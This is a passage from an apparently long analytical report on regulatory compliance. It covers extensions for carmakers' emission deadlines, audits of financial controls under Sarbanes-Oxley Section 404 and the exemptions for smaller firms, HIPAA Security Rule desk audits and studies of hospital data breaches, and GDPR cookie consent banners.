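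A regulator can also learn things from an application for more time that it would otherwise struggle to find out. A legal settlement had barred carmakers from sharing their research on emission controls since 1969, and the historian Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the result as an information vacuum. In the suspension hearings, the EPA could demand test results from carmakers and their suppliers and compare them.

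However, conditions on an extension are only effective if the regulator is willing to refuse it. Relative to sales, Chrysler had spent about a third as much on emission control as General Motors and Ford. It had also passed over the most experienced converter supplier, largely to save about $5 a car. Ruckelshaus had "serious reservations" about Chrysler's good faith but granted the extension because a refusal could have closed the company and put many innocent employees out of work.

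Leniency of this kind can hurt the firms that prepared. The D.C. Circuit worried that this would happen to Ford, which seemed to be ahead. If the EPA held to the 1975 limits and then relaxed them at the last minute to help the slowest company, Ford would already have paid to equip its factories and would be selling cars that cost more and drove worse than its rivals'. The California rule reduced this risk because every manufacturer, including Chrysler, knew more than a year in advance what it had to build.

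## Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404: audited financial controls and the firms given more time

Small companies on the American stock market got easier terms than the carmakers or the railroads. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to have their financial controls audited, and larger companies had to comply from late 2004. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the market, postponed the date for smaller companies several times, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. The delays and the exemption let researchers compare companies just above the size limit with those just below it.

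### What managers and auditors have to do

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. A financial control is a routine that keeps errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as a rule that the employee who approves a supplier's invoice may not also send the money. Section 404(a) requires managers to state in each annual report whether these controls were effective at the end of the company's fiscal year. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to give a signed opinion, called an attestation, on the same question. A material weakness is a flaw in the controls serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed, and a company with even one cannot describe its controls as effective.

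Managers can report on their own controls merely to comply, so the auditor's attestation is meant to tie their report to controls that work. According to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), the auditor must test both the design of the controls and whether they operate in practice, including controls that an ordinary audit would not test. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) explains that at a company exempt from attestation, the auditor must still find out what the controls are and whether they exist, but may choose whether to test that they work.

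Managers and auditors judge the controls as they stand at year-end, so a company that discovers a weakness in March and repairs it by December can report effective controls. This gives managers a reason to make repairs before each year-end.

A company's duties depend mainly on its public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. The table shows the main dates for US companies, from GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013), GAO's 2025 report and the SEC's proposal.

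| From | Companies | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| November 2004 | Float of $75 million or more | Managers' assessment and auditor's attestation |
| December 2007 | Float below $75 million | Managers' assessment |
| July 2010 | Float below $75 million | Permanently exempt from attestation |
| 2012 | Newly listed, with revenue below about $1 billion | Exempt from attestation for up to five years |
| 2020 | Float below $700 million and revenue below $100 million | Exempt from attestation |
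| Proposed in 2026 | Float below $2 billion, and all newly listed companies for five years | Exempt from attestation |

### The first-year rush and the new standard

Auditors had little time to prepare. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit regulator that the Act created to supervise them, adopted its first standard for auditing controls in 2004, the same year that larger companies needed the audits. The companies had to write down their controls, test them and fill the gaps, so they hired staff and consultants and bought software to automate parts of the work. Managers also had to assess their controls against a recognised framework. Regulators gave as an example the framework that COSO, a private committee, published in 1992. Its five components include risk assessment and monitoring.

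Nobody knows how much of the money improved controls and how much only documented them. The spending itself is hard to measure because the software often serves other purposes and auditors do not bill separately for an attestation. One study that GAO reviewed estimated that, at companies first needing an attestation between 2004 and 2007, auditors' total fees rose by more than 50% in the first year, compared with about 8% at companies that already needed one. Auditors received almost half of what companies spent on Section 404, according to survey data from 2013. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, internal costs averaged about $700,000 at companies with one location and about $1.6 million at those with ten or more.

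In 2007, after companies had complained about the cost, the PCAOB issued a new standard that dropped procedures it considered unnecessary. An auditor now starts by asking which figures in the accounts could contain a serious error, and concentrates on the controls over those figures. At a chain of shops, that would mean more work on stock and sales and less on petty cash. The SEC gave managers similar guidance. A 2011 study by the SEC's staff found that costs fell significantly afterwards. However, Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012), in *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, found that smaller firms still paid proportionately more. (Dodd-Frank is the 2010 law that contained the exemption.)

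The first year is still expensive. In GAO's sample of 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. They had already risen by $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies paid their auditors to look at the controls early. The year after, they rose by only $47,000. The 13% increase is far below the 50% increase of the early years, though the samples differ.

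Some small companies prepared for the postponed date of June 2010. The number that voluntarily obtained an attestation rose by 70% between 2008 and 2009, to 435 out of 6,285, and GAO thought some of them probably did so because of the coming date. Congress granted the exemption about five weeks after the date, so the other 93% had been better off waiting.

The SEC estimates that fewer than 6% of exempt companies bought an attestation in 2024. It takes this as a sign that the cost exceeds the benefit for most of them, but cautions that companies may ignore benefits to outsiders, such as greater confidence among investors. The term L in the first section's inequality also leaves out effects on outsiders, because it counts only a company's own loss.

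### Whether the accounts became more reliable

Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, used the size limits as a natural experiment. American companies with a float under $75 million could delay all of Section 404, and foreign companies under $700 million could delay the auditor's part. Iliev found that Section 404 made reported earnings more conservative, roughly what Congress wanted after a series of scandals over inflated profits. It also imposed real costs and, on balance, lowered the market value of small companies. Average annual audit fees rose from $370,700 to $882,300, according to what appears to be an early abstract of the paper quoted by Sequence Inc.

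A share price should reflect both the benefits and the cost of better accounts, so the fall in value suggests that investors in these companies thought the protection too expensive. But this evidence comes from the early years, before the new standard, and from the smallest companies that had to comply, for which fixed costs weigh most. The comparison also assumes that companies did not hold down their float to stay under the limit. They had a reason to do so, and researchers have found companies bunching just below other disclosure thresholds.

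Most of the other evidence uses restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. In a 2013 report, GAO counted 6,436 restatements by 4,536 companies from 2005 to 2011. Exempt companies were more likely to restate than the rest in every year except 2005, but the gap was modest. They made up almost 64% of the companies that restated and 60% of all companies, so their restatement rate was less than a fifth higher than that of other companies. Size alone could explain the gap, because exempt companies are smaller, and small companies tend to have less developed controls whatever the law requires.

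However, companies restate their accounts only when somebody finds an error, and SEC officials told GAO that the likelihood of detection could differ between the two groups. If errors at exempt companies more often go unnoticed, the true gap is wider than the recorded one.

SEC figures for 2014 to 2016, which GAO reproduces in its 2025 report, show that the smallest companies, all exempt from attestation, issued material restatements no more often than companies in the next size group, which needed an attestation. An average of 2.5% of the smallest companies issued one each year, compared with 2.7% of the next group and 1.5% of the largest companies. These figures leave out newly listed companies with an exemption, whose rate was 4%, possibly because they are younger.

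GAO also examined 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73%) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 non-exempt companies (59%). GAO warns that the sample does not represent companies in general. With groups this small, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in seven even if the true shares were equal. The figures also don't measure how often companies in either group restate.

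Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, found that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some of these companies misreported the state of their controls and left weaknesses unrepaired, which cost them an estimated $719 million in operating performance. Their share prices also took longer to fall than if the companies had disclosed the weaknesses, and the researchers valued that delay at $935 million.

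The last two figures shouldn't be added together, because poorer operating performance is a real loss, whereas a delayed fall in the share price mostly moves money from investors who bought too early to those who sold in time. The savings are also incomplete, since they cover audit fees but not staff time. Even so, the $719 million is nearly twice the savings, and the companies bore it. If the estimate is right, some managers who were glad to avoid the audit had underestimated L and would have gained from being audited.

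The newest evidence is less favourable to attestation. After the SEC exempted low-revenue companies in 2020, far fewer of them obtained an attestation. A study that the SEC cites found no significant difference between these companies and those still covered, either in the weaknesses that managers disclosed or in the quality of the accounts. This is another natural comparison, but the companies had all had their controls audited not long before, so the study may have been done too early to detect an effect. The SEC expects any effect of its new proposal on controls to be gradual for the same reason.

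The case that Section 404 had some effect on companies' accounts is reasonable for the first years and weak for recent ones. Both findings are quite possibly correct, because auditors have since learned to consider controls in every audit, including those of exempt companies.

### Weaknesses that came to light too late

An attestation should also warn investors before something goes wrong. Rice and Weber tested this in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* by examining companies that had restated their accounts and that, in hindsight, had weak controls when they made the errors. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness in the control reports published with the faulty accounts. The other companies and their auditors had called the controls effective. The share that reported a weakness fell over time.

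Later studies found similar rates. A 2023 study that GAO describes found that auditors had given 34% of restating companies an adverse opinion on their controls during the period of the errors or the year before. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditors revised once the problem was public. A 2017 study of 127 frauds found that auditors had reported material weaknesses beforehand in 36 of them, or 28%.

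These figures suggest that d, the chance that an inspector can tell a control from a document, is about a third. The true value is probably higher, because the sample leaves out cases where an auditor finds a weakness and the company repairs it before any error occurs. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to weaknesses that don't lead to a restatement.

Some companies probably knew about weaknesses and chose not to report them. Companies that needed outside capital were less likely to report a weakness, and needing to raise money makes a weakness more awkward to announce but no harder to see. Larger companies, clients of the biggest audit firms, and companies that paid their auditor more for other services were also less likely to report one. The last of these findings fits the wider concern about auditors who depend on their clients' fees. Reports were more common where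 the auditor had put in more effort, where the auditor or the managers had recently changed, and where the company was already in poor financial health.

Rice and Weber then joined Biyu Wu to study what happened to companies that did report material weaknesses. Their sample, described in the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, contained 659 companies that restated their financial statements between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Of these, 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand. The other 525 had not, although 314 of them admitted to weaknesses when they restated.

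The companies that had warned of a weakness fared worse than those that had not. The SEC was about 6% more likely to take action against them, and shareholders were 5% to 10% more likely to bring a class action. Their top managers were 15% to 26% more likely to leave, and a change of auditor was 6% to 9% more likely. The researchers adjusted for the size and duration of the misstatement and for the share price reaction. The pattern held among companies that seemed to have misstated their accounts on purpose. The study found no sign that anyone suffered for failing to report a weakness.

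The likely reason is that a manager who has signed a statement admitting to weak controls cannot later claim ignorance of them. This makes it easier for the SEC, and presumably shareholders' lawyers, to bring a case. A manager who reported effective controls can still claim ignorance, and whoever brings the case must then prove otherwise.

Suppose a company that stays silent about a weakness in its financial controls has a 12% chance of restating its accounts and, if it restates, a 30% chance of being sued. Its overall risk of a lawsuit is then 3.6%. If an earlier warning raises the chance of a lawsuit after a restatement to 36%, the warning lowers the overall risk only if it also cuts the chance of restating to below 10%. The company would do better still to repair the weakness quietly before year-end, which Section 404 permits. Managers therefore have the least reason to be candid about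 weaknesses they cannot repair in time, which are the ones investors most need to hear about.

The companies that gave a warning may have had worse problems than the others in ways that the adjustments missed, which would weaken this conclusion. The study also covers only companies that restated, so it leaves out any that reported a weakness, fixed it and never faced a penalty. Reporting a weakness may therefore be a better choice than the results suggest, though a manager who expects a restatement anyway would still do well to keep quiet.

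### Inspecting the auditors

Unlike buyers of audits in some other fields, companies subject to Section 404 can check their auditor's record, because the PCAOB inspects auditors and publishes the results for each large firm by name. It conducts yearly inspections of firms that audit more than 100 listed companies and inspects smaller firms once every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Inspectors review a selection of audits and look for cases in which the auditor signed an opinion on the accounts or the controls without enough evidence.

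PCAOB inspectors find many deficiencies in audits. The table combines figures from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) and Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025).

| Year of inspection | Deficient audits, all inspected firms | Deficient audits, four largest firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
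| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |

Ho and Flook (2026) report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that the rate for the four largest firms, which audit about 80% of the market by value, dropped to 8% in 2025. The rates for the next two firms were much higher, at 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, though BDO's had been 86% two years earlier.

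The inspectors choose most of these audits because they look risky, so the rates overstate the problem among audits in general. In a deficient audit, the auditor could not show why the accounts should be right, although they may still have been correct. An attestation signed without that support is closer to a compliance document than to a check on the accounts.

The rate more than doubled in three years and then fell by two-thirds in two. These swings could have come from changes in the audits themselves, in which audits were inspected, or in how strict the inspectors were. EY, one of the four largest firms, credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. PCAOB officials told GAO that their approach to inspections had not changed.

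Auditors and company representatives disagreed, and told GAO that inspectors had been finding more minor problems and demanding more documentation. One member of a company's audit committee said its auditor had spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while the fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. This is a single anecdote from a paying customer, but it points to a real hazard, because inspectors learn about an audit largely from the auditor's files, and a firm can improve those without improving the audit.

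### The proposal of 2026

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to limit attestation to companies that have a float of at least $2 billion and have been public for five years. The change would exempt 1,596 more companies, about 60% of those that now need an attestation. The companies above the new limit hold 93.5% of the market's total float. Managers of exempt companies would still have to assess their own controls.

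American audit firms are trying to prevent the loss of more than $400 million in fees, according to a *Financial Times* story summarised by Umesh (2026) in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*. That is about $250,000 per company, close to GAO's median for companies that became subject to the audit requirement. The firms' warnings about investor protection deserve some skepticism because they have so much at stake.

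The argument for earlier exemptions, that a fixed cost weighs too heavily on small companies, is much less persuasive here because 964 of the 1,596 companies are in the SEC's largest size category. A company enters that category with a float of $700 million, and $250,000 is less than 0.04% of that. The SEC also argues that larger, more established companies have fewer weak controls for an auditor to find, and that analysts, journalists and big investors already watch them. It hopes lower costs will persuade more companies to go public, but the five-year exemption would apply to any new listing, including technology companies worth more than $1 trillion.

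In a July letter to the SEC, the law professor George Georgiev supported simpler categories but objected to the proposal (Georgiev, 2026). He argued that Congress designed the exemption for new companies as a temporary on-ramp, and that the proposal would make lighter duties the permanent default for about 81% of the companies the SEC analysed. The SEC had not yet decided on the proposal in September 2026.

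Research offers limited guidance on companies of this size. Iliev's American comparison covers companies near the $75 million limit, and the 2020 study covers companies with revenue below $100 million. The SEC acknowledges that much of the research dates from the first years of Section 404 and may not predict what would happen now. If the SEC adopts the proposal, researchers will be able to compare much larger companies on either side of the $2 billion limit, but only after the exemption has taken effect.

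## The HIPAA Security Rule: risk analyses on paper and breaches in hospitals

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write national standards for health information. One of them, the Security Rule, requires hospitals, health plans and other organisations to protect electronic patient data. Most had to comply by April 2005, and small health plans by April 2006. Under Section 404, an outside auditor tests a large company's financial controls every year, but American hospitals face no such routine check on how they protect patient data.

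### What the rule requires

The Security Rule applies to healthcare providers, health plans and the clearinghouses that process their billing data. In 2009 Congress extended it to their contractors, such as billing companies. The rule doesn't specify products. As Angst and colleagues explain, an organisation may use any security measures that let it meet the standards reasonably and appropriately, so the same text applies to a two-doctor practice and a chain of a hundred hospitals. Some measures are "required", while others, including encryption and the testing of backup plans, are "addressable", which means an organisation can replace or omit them if it records a good reason.

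The two most important required measures are risk analysis and risk management. Risk analysis is an accurate and thorough assessment of the risks to all the electronic patient data an organisation holds. Risk management means using security measures to reduce those risks to a reasonable and appropriate level.

Suppose a clinic lists everywhere it keeps patient data and finds that a nurse carries 3,000 records on a laptop for home visits. It judges that theft is fairly likely and would do serious damage, so it rates the risk as high. It then has to encrypt the laptop or take the records off it, and check that somebody has done so. A clinic that never lists the laptop has no sensible basis for deciding whether encryption is reasonable in its circumstances. A poor risk analysis therefore also weakens an organisation's decisions about the addressable measures.

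The law requires a written risk analysis, but the analysis makes patients safer only if it describes the organisation's own systems and somebody acts on it.

### What organisations bought

The cheapest product vendors sold for meeting these duties was a manual of template policies. Consultants and security firms would carry out the risk analysis for a fee, and other companies sold security products that buyers assumed covered the whole rule. HHS offers a free risk assessment tool, which it recommends to smaller organisations.

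A separate federal programme increased the demand. It paid providers up to $44,000 through Medicare or $63,750 through Medicaid to adopt electronic health records, according to the vendor Bluesight's page *Meaningful Use Security Risk Assessments and HIPAA*. To get the money, a provider had to perform a security risk assessment, but it had to cover only the data in the provider's certified record system, so it might leave out the nurse's laptop. Providers later commonly submitted these narrower assessments to the regulator as evidence that they had met the Security Rule.

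### The desk audits of 2016 and 2017

The Office for Civil Rights, the part of HHS that enforces the rule, piloted on-site audits in 2012. Its *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) describes the cheaper method it tried next, which involved no site visits. The office drew 166 providers, health plans and clearinghouses at random from categories such as hospitals and pharmacies, and later 41 of their contractors. Each had ten business days to upload its policies and evidence that it followed them. Auditors compared these files with a published protocol, sent out draft findings and invited replies.

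The office randomly assigned 63 of the 166 organisations to a security audit and the rest to an audit of privacy and breach notification. It audited the security of all 41 contractors. A rating of 1 or 2 meant an organisation at least substantially met the requirement, and a 5 meant it had shown no serious attempt to comply.

| Rating | Risk analysis, providers and plans | Risk analysis, contractors | Risk management, providers and plans | Risk management, contractors |
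|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 15 | 8 |
| 4 | 21 | 12 | 28 | 21 |
| 5 | 13 | 6 | 16 | 7 |
| **Share rated 1 or 2** | **14%** | **17%** | **6%** | **12%** |

More than a decade after the compliance date, about one in seven providers and plans (14%) had an adequate risk analysis, and one in sixteen managed its risks adequately. With a sample of 63, the true figure for risk analysis could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 25%, and even 25% would be poor. The contractors' slightly better results could easily be due to chance.

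Many organisations sent in template manuals with no sign that anyone had adapted them or put them into practice. The rating scale gives policies copied from an association's template as an example of a 4, or "negligible efforts". Some files had nothing to do with the subject, such as a description of a patient's prescription coverage. Providers commonly sent records of a security vendor's work without a risk analysis to explain why they needed it. Outside firms that performed risk analyses for clients "frequently failed to meet the requirements", and some clients wrongly assumed that a security product they had bought satisfied the whole rule. These buyers may have been sincere, but they had bought a credence good, and many found out that it was inadequate only when the regulator read it.

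A few organisations did better over time. One small provider had an inadequate analysis in 2010, a much improved one in 2013 and a comprehensive one in 2015. Another wrote an appropriate risk management plan in 2013 but never updated it.

Organisations did much better on duties that an outsider can easily check. About 73% had posted their privacy notice prominently on their website, and 71% had told patients about a breach on time. But visibility doesn't fully explain the difference, because the text of the privacy notice is also public and only 35% had an adequate notice.

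A desk audit measures paperwork, so an organisation with good security and bad files would have scored poorly. Of the 56 organisations that replied to their draft findings on risk analysis, 20 said they had misread the law or the request for documents. Still, most organisations could not produce the paperwork, even though it was the easiest part of the duty.

### Eight requirements out of 180

*The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2024) reviewed the audits and found that they had tested eight of the protocol's 180 requirements. Only two of the eight, risk analysis and risk management, came from the Security Rule. The auditors tested no physical safeguards, such as locks, and no technical ones, such as controls on who can open a record. They could spot a bad document, but a well-written one would probably have passed even if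 the organization had done none of what it described.

The auditors found serious problems at more than 70 organisations. The office then opened one compliance review under the Security Rule and two under the privacy and breach rules. It did not require the audited organisations to correct anything. It had also planned a smaller number of full on-site audits but never carried them out, and it did not audit anyone between 2017 and the watchdog's report.

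The office blamed a lack of money, as it had in 2013, when it told the watchdog that Congress had not funded a permanent audit programme, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Did Not Meet All Federal Requirements*. It also argued that the audits were voluntary and meant as technical assistance, so compulsory corrections might discourage organisations from taking part. If some did decline, the true compliance rates were probably even lower. An organisation could also pay a penalty instead of agreeing to a correction plan. The watchdog answered that paying a penalty does not end the duty to comply.

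In July 2026 the HHS Office of Inspector General marked as implemented its recommendation to audit physical and technical safeguards. It closed as unimplemented the recommendation to make sure that organisations correct their deficiencies.

In terms of the first section's inequality, auditors recognised copied manuals, but they inspected very few organisations and almost never followed up with a penalty. The office also investigates complaints, and the law firm Clark Hill wrote in 2026 that the office's recent enforcement still concentrated on basic duties such as risk analysis. That gives organisations some reason to have a risk analysis on file.

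The number of reported breaches affecting at least 500 people rose by 87% between 2016 and 2022. Attackers also changed during this period, so the increase does not show that the rule failed. In 2023 the office reported that large breaches involving ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, had risen by 278% in four years.

### Investment before and after a breach

Two statistical studies examine whether security measures prevent breaches in healthcare, and under what conditions. Neither is an experiment or has a comparison group of organizations not covered by the Security Rule, so they cannot show what the rule itself achieved. They are therefore weaker evidence than the comparisons of companies above and below the Section 404 size limits.

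In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) examined 2,386 healthcare organisations using data from 2005 to 2009. They separated proactive investments, made before an organisation has had a breach, from reactive ones, made afterwards. They used a Cox proportional hazards model, a method from survival research. The hazard is the chance that an organisation that has not yet had a breach will have one in the next short period. The model estimates how much each factor multiplies that chance when the other factors stay the same. It can also include organisations that had no breach during the study, even though it is unknown whether they had one later.

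The main analysis counted security controls. A second version estimated their cost and gave consistent results. In that version, each additional unit of proactive investment multiplied the hazard by 0.960, a reduction of 4%, while reactive investment had no detectable effect. Where a legal requirement applied, the multiplier for proactive investment rose by a factor of 1.032 to about 0.99, so the same investment reduced the hazard by only 1%. The estimate behind the 1.032 is a little under two standard errors from zero, so the weakening is less certain than the benefit.

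One possible explanation, given in Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a class summary of the paper, is that an organisation under a mandate may try to satisfy it instead of analysing its own threats. The desk auditors found the same mistake in template manuals. The summary also reports that investment had larger benefits across a state than within a single organisation. This suggests that one hospital's security partly protects others, a benefit that L in the inequality leaves out.

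But the study gives little support to the idea that regulation makes hospitals less safe. In the same model, the legal requirement was associated with a hazard about 79% lower for an organisation with no investment, so an organisation could get less from each extra dollar under a mandate and still be safer overall. The Security Rule applied throughout the period, so this comparison presumably reflects other laws, perhaps ones that differed between states.

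An earlier study by the same researchers suggests which hospitals benefit from a mandate. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) used data from 243 hospitals and equations that allowed breaches and compliance to influence each other. Compliance significantly improved actual security in hospitals with immature security operations but made no difference in those with mature ones. The study used hospitals' perceptions of their compliance, which is a soft measure, but the pattern is plausible because a hospital that has hardly thought about security may learn something even from a checklist.

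### Two kinds of hospital

Angst and colleagues tried to separate symbolic adopters, which take on security measures for appearance, from substantive ones. They followed US hospitals from 2005 to 2013, as many as 5,882 in a year, and recorded 938 breaches. They measured investment by counting how many of ten security technologies, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint readers, each hospital had. The median hospital had one in 2005 and four in 2013.

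No database records which hospitals are symbolic adopters, so Angst and colleagues used a growth mixture model, a method for finding hidden groups in data that change over time. They assumed there were two groups of hospitals, and the model estimated how the likelihood of a breach changed in each group and the probability that each hospital belonged to each one. Breaches rose steeply in one group and levelled off after 2006 in the other. The researchers labelled the first group symbolic and the second substantive, but the model cannot show whether the type of adoption caused the difference.

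As theory had predicted, symbolic adopters were more often small, old, for-profit, religious and slow to take up new technology, and belonged to smaller hospital chains. Teaching hospitals were less often symbolic adopters, contrary to the theory.

The link between having more security technologies and having a breach grew stronger each year in the symbolic group but did not change significantly in the substantive group. The researchers conclude that security investment is more effective when a hospital integrates it deeply, and that the benefit takes at least a year to appear.

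The results are less encouraging than that conclusion. Angst and colleagues had expected breaches to fall as substantive adopters added technology, but the data did not support this. In 2005 each additional technology was associated with about 46% higher odds of a breach in the substantive group, and the later estimates show no decline. Substantive adopters did better only relative to the symbolic group, whose breaches kept rising. The researchers suggest that publicity about advanced security attracts hackers. Hospitals with more technology may also notice more of their breaches, and the researchers cite an estimate that only one breach in ten becomes known.

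The labels are the weakest part of the analysis because the model sorts hospitals by their breach histories. A group called symbolic because its breaches rose will necessarily have rising breaches. The hospital characteristics give the labels some independent support, but a small, old hospital may have more breaches because it is poor and runs outdated software, even if its staff are sincere about security.

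The symbolic group must also be small. The model predicted that by 2013 symbolic adopters would be about 38 percentage points more likely to have a breach than substantive adopters, yet only 2.1% of all hospitals had one that year. If the prediction is roughly right, at most about one hospital in eighteen can be a symbolic adopter. The desk audits found that 86% of providers and plans lacked an adequate risk analysis, which is hard to reconcile with such a small group unless many hospitals with poor paperwork have reasonable security or have been lucky.

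The two main studies also reach different conclusions about whether security investment reduces breaches on average, which may be partly because they counted technologies and breaches differently. Angst and colleagues included technologies that Kwon and Johnson left out, such as fingerprint readers and single sign-on. They also counted a breach at a hospital chain as a breach at all its hospitals, which gave them 515 affected hospitals up to 2010, compared with 234 in the other study. Both sets of results fit the view that buying more security products does not reliably protect a hospital, but there is little evidence that symbolic adoption is the reason.

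### An update with a moving date

In January 2025 HHS proposed the largest revision of the Security Rule in more than a decade. According to Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026), it would end the distinction between required and addressable measures, expand the encryption requirements and make multi-factor login mandatory. Organisations would also have to list their equipment, map their networks and test for vulnerabilities. They would have 240 days from publication of the final rule to comply, according to *HIPAA 2026 Updates*, a page by the compliance vendor Medcurity.

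The update is partly a response to the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which caused the largest breach of health data in US history. Clark Hill adds that multi-factor login and encryption are already widely accepted as good practice. They are also much easier to inspect than a risk analysis, because an inspector can check whether a password alone is enough to log in. Under the update, an organisation that failed such a test could no longer defend itself with a written explanation of why it had left the measure out.

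Opponents object mainly to the cost and practical difficulty, especially for small and rural providers. In December 2025 a coalition of about 100 healthcare organisations asked HHS to withdraw the proposal, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026). A hospital that can barely pay its nurses might reasonably see a network map as a poor use of money, and might well buy a template if it had to produce one in 240 days.

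Makers of health-record software have a narrower complaint. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) points out that the proposal would require encryption to follow "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The wording presumably keeps the rule from going out of date, but it leaves vendors and consultants to decide what the law means.

HHS had planned to finish the update in May 2026. It has since moved the estimate to July 2027 and reclassified the project as a long-term action, without giving a reason. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects only the less controversial parts to survive. A long wait would not be unusual. *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026) reports that HHS took nearly six years to finish a separate change to its health privacy rule, which it completed in November 2026.

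Some vendors used the proposed changes in their marketing without waiting for a final rule. Medcurity cited the expected May 2026 date to warn that organisations which delayed would be "scrambling". *HIPAA 2026 Updates*, a page by the vendor Arhivix, falsely states that the new rule took effect on February 16, 2026. A hospital that believed this may have bought either another manual or useful encryption a few years early.

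Clearer requirements would make violations easier to recognise, but they would not increase the number of inspections or help poor hospitals pay for compliance. A bill that Democratic senators reintroduced in September 2026 tries to address both problems by combining stricter standards and tighter enforcement with $1.3 billion for hospitals (Muoio, 2026, *Democratic senators reintroduce bill outlining stiffer cybersecurity standards, $1.3B hospital implementation assistance*).

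## The GDPR: consent banners, privacy software and changes in data collection

Anyone with a web browser can see how a website asks permission to track its visitors, whereas an inspector has to request files or visit a hospital to see how it protects its records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) set a high standard for permission to track people online from 25 May 2018, a compliance date that lawmakers had fixed two years earlier. It covers almost any organisation that handles personal data in Europe or offers services to people there. Its most visible result is the consent banner, which asks visitors to accept cookies, small files that a website stores in their browsers. Advertising companies whose code runs on many websites use cookies to recognise the same person across them.

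### The rush before the date

Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, tracked the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 EU member states through most of 2018. Despite two years' notice, more than 60% of the websites did not change their privacy policies in 2016 or 2017, and half updated them in May 2018. The share with a cookie notice rose from 46% in January to 62% by the end of May, but only about one more percentage point by November. American drug approvals cluster similarly before a deadline.

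Companies also emailed customers to ask for renewed consent, and some websites blocked visitors from Europe. Degeling's team, working from Germany, found pages that would not open because of the visitor's location.

Before the GDPR, a 2009 amendment to the ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law, already required consent for any cookie that a website did not strictly need. The EU's highest court later read the old definition of consent as strictly as the GDPR's. The GDPR changed the penalty, which can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, think panic about fines explains the rush. Regulators then did little about online tracking for several years.

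Besides consent banners, vendors sold software for other GDPR requirements. An organisation must usually keep a record of the personal data it processes, so firms bought data-mapping tools, which search a firm's systems and list the personal data in them. Organisations normally have one month to answer a person who asks to see or delete their data, which created a market for software that logs and tracks these requests. Some organisations also had to appoint a data protection officer. Outsiders can rarely tell how well these measures work inside a firm, so most of the evidence on GDPR tools concerns banners.

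Suppliers of banner software call their products consent management platforms. By October 2019, 117 suppliers had registered with the advertising industry's consent scheme. Many websites started with a free program and later moved to a larger commercial product.

### How a banner records a choice

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. A visitor has to do something to give it, such as clicking a button. Scrolling or leaving a pre-ticked box alone does not count. The website must ask before it stores any cookie that requires consent, name the companies that will receive the data and let the visitor agree to one purpose without agreeing to the rest. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the website must be able to prove that it has consent.

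Regulators disagree about some details. In France, closing the banner counts as a refusal, but in Sweden it does not. The Danish regulator considers a green "accept" button an unfair nudge, while few other regulators have a view on button colours.

When somebody opens a news site, the banner software checks the browser for an earlier choice. If it finds none, or the choice has expired, it shows the banner and saves the answer. Many platforms save it as a consent string, a line of code that identifies the platform, the purposes the visitor has agreed to and the advertisers that may use the data. IAB Europe, a trade body for online advertising, published the format in April 2018, a month before the compliance date. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, decoded a string from the website of the French magazine *Télérama*. That string gave permission for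 all five purposes in the scheme and for a list of advertisers numbered up to 556. Any advertising company with code on the page can ask the platform for the string, or receive it as part of a web address.

The string is only a message, and an advertiser can ignore it. Browsers don't let one website delete another's cookies, so a visitor can opt out of an advertiser's cookies only if the advertiser cooperates. A banner avoids this problem, and is a working control, if it keeps the advertiser's code from loading until the visitor agrees. If the code loads anyway, the banner is just a compliance document. In 2018 Degeling and colleagues found only 37 websites that asked for explicit consent before setting cookies.

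### Early tests of banners

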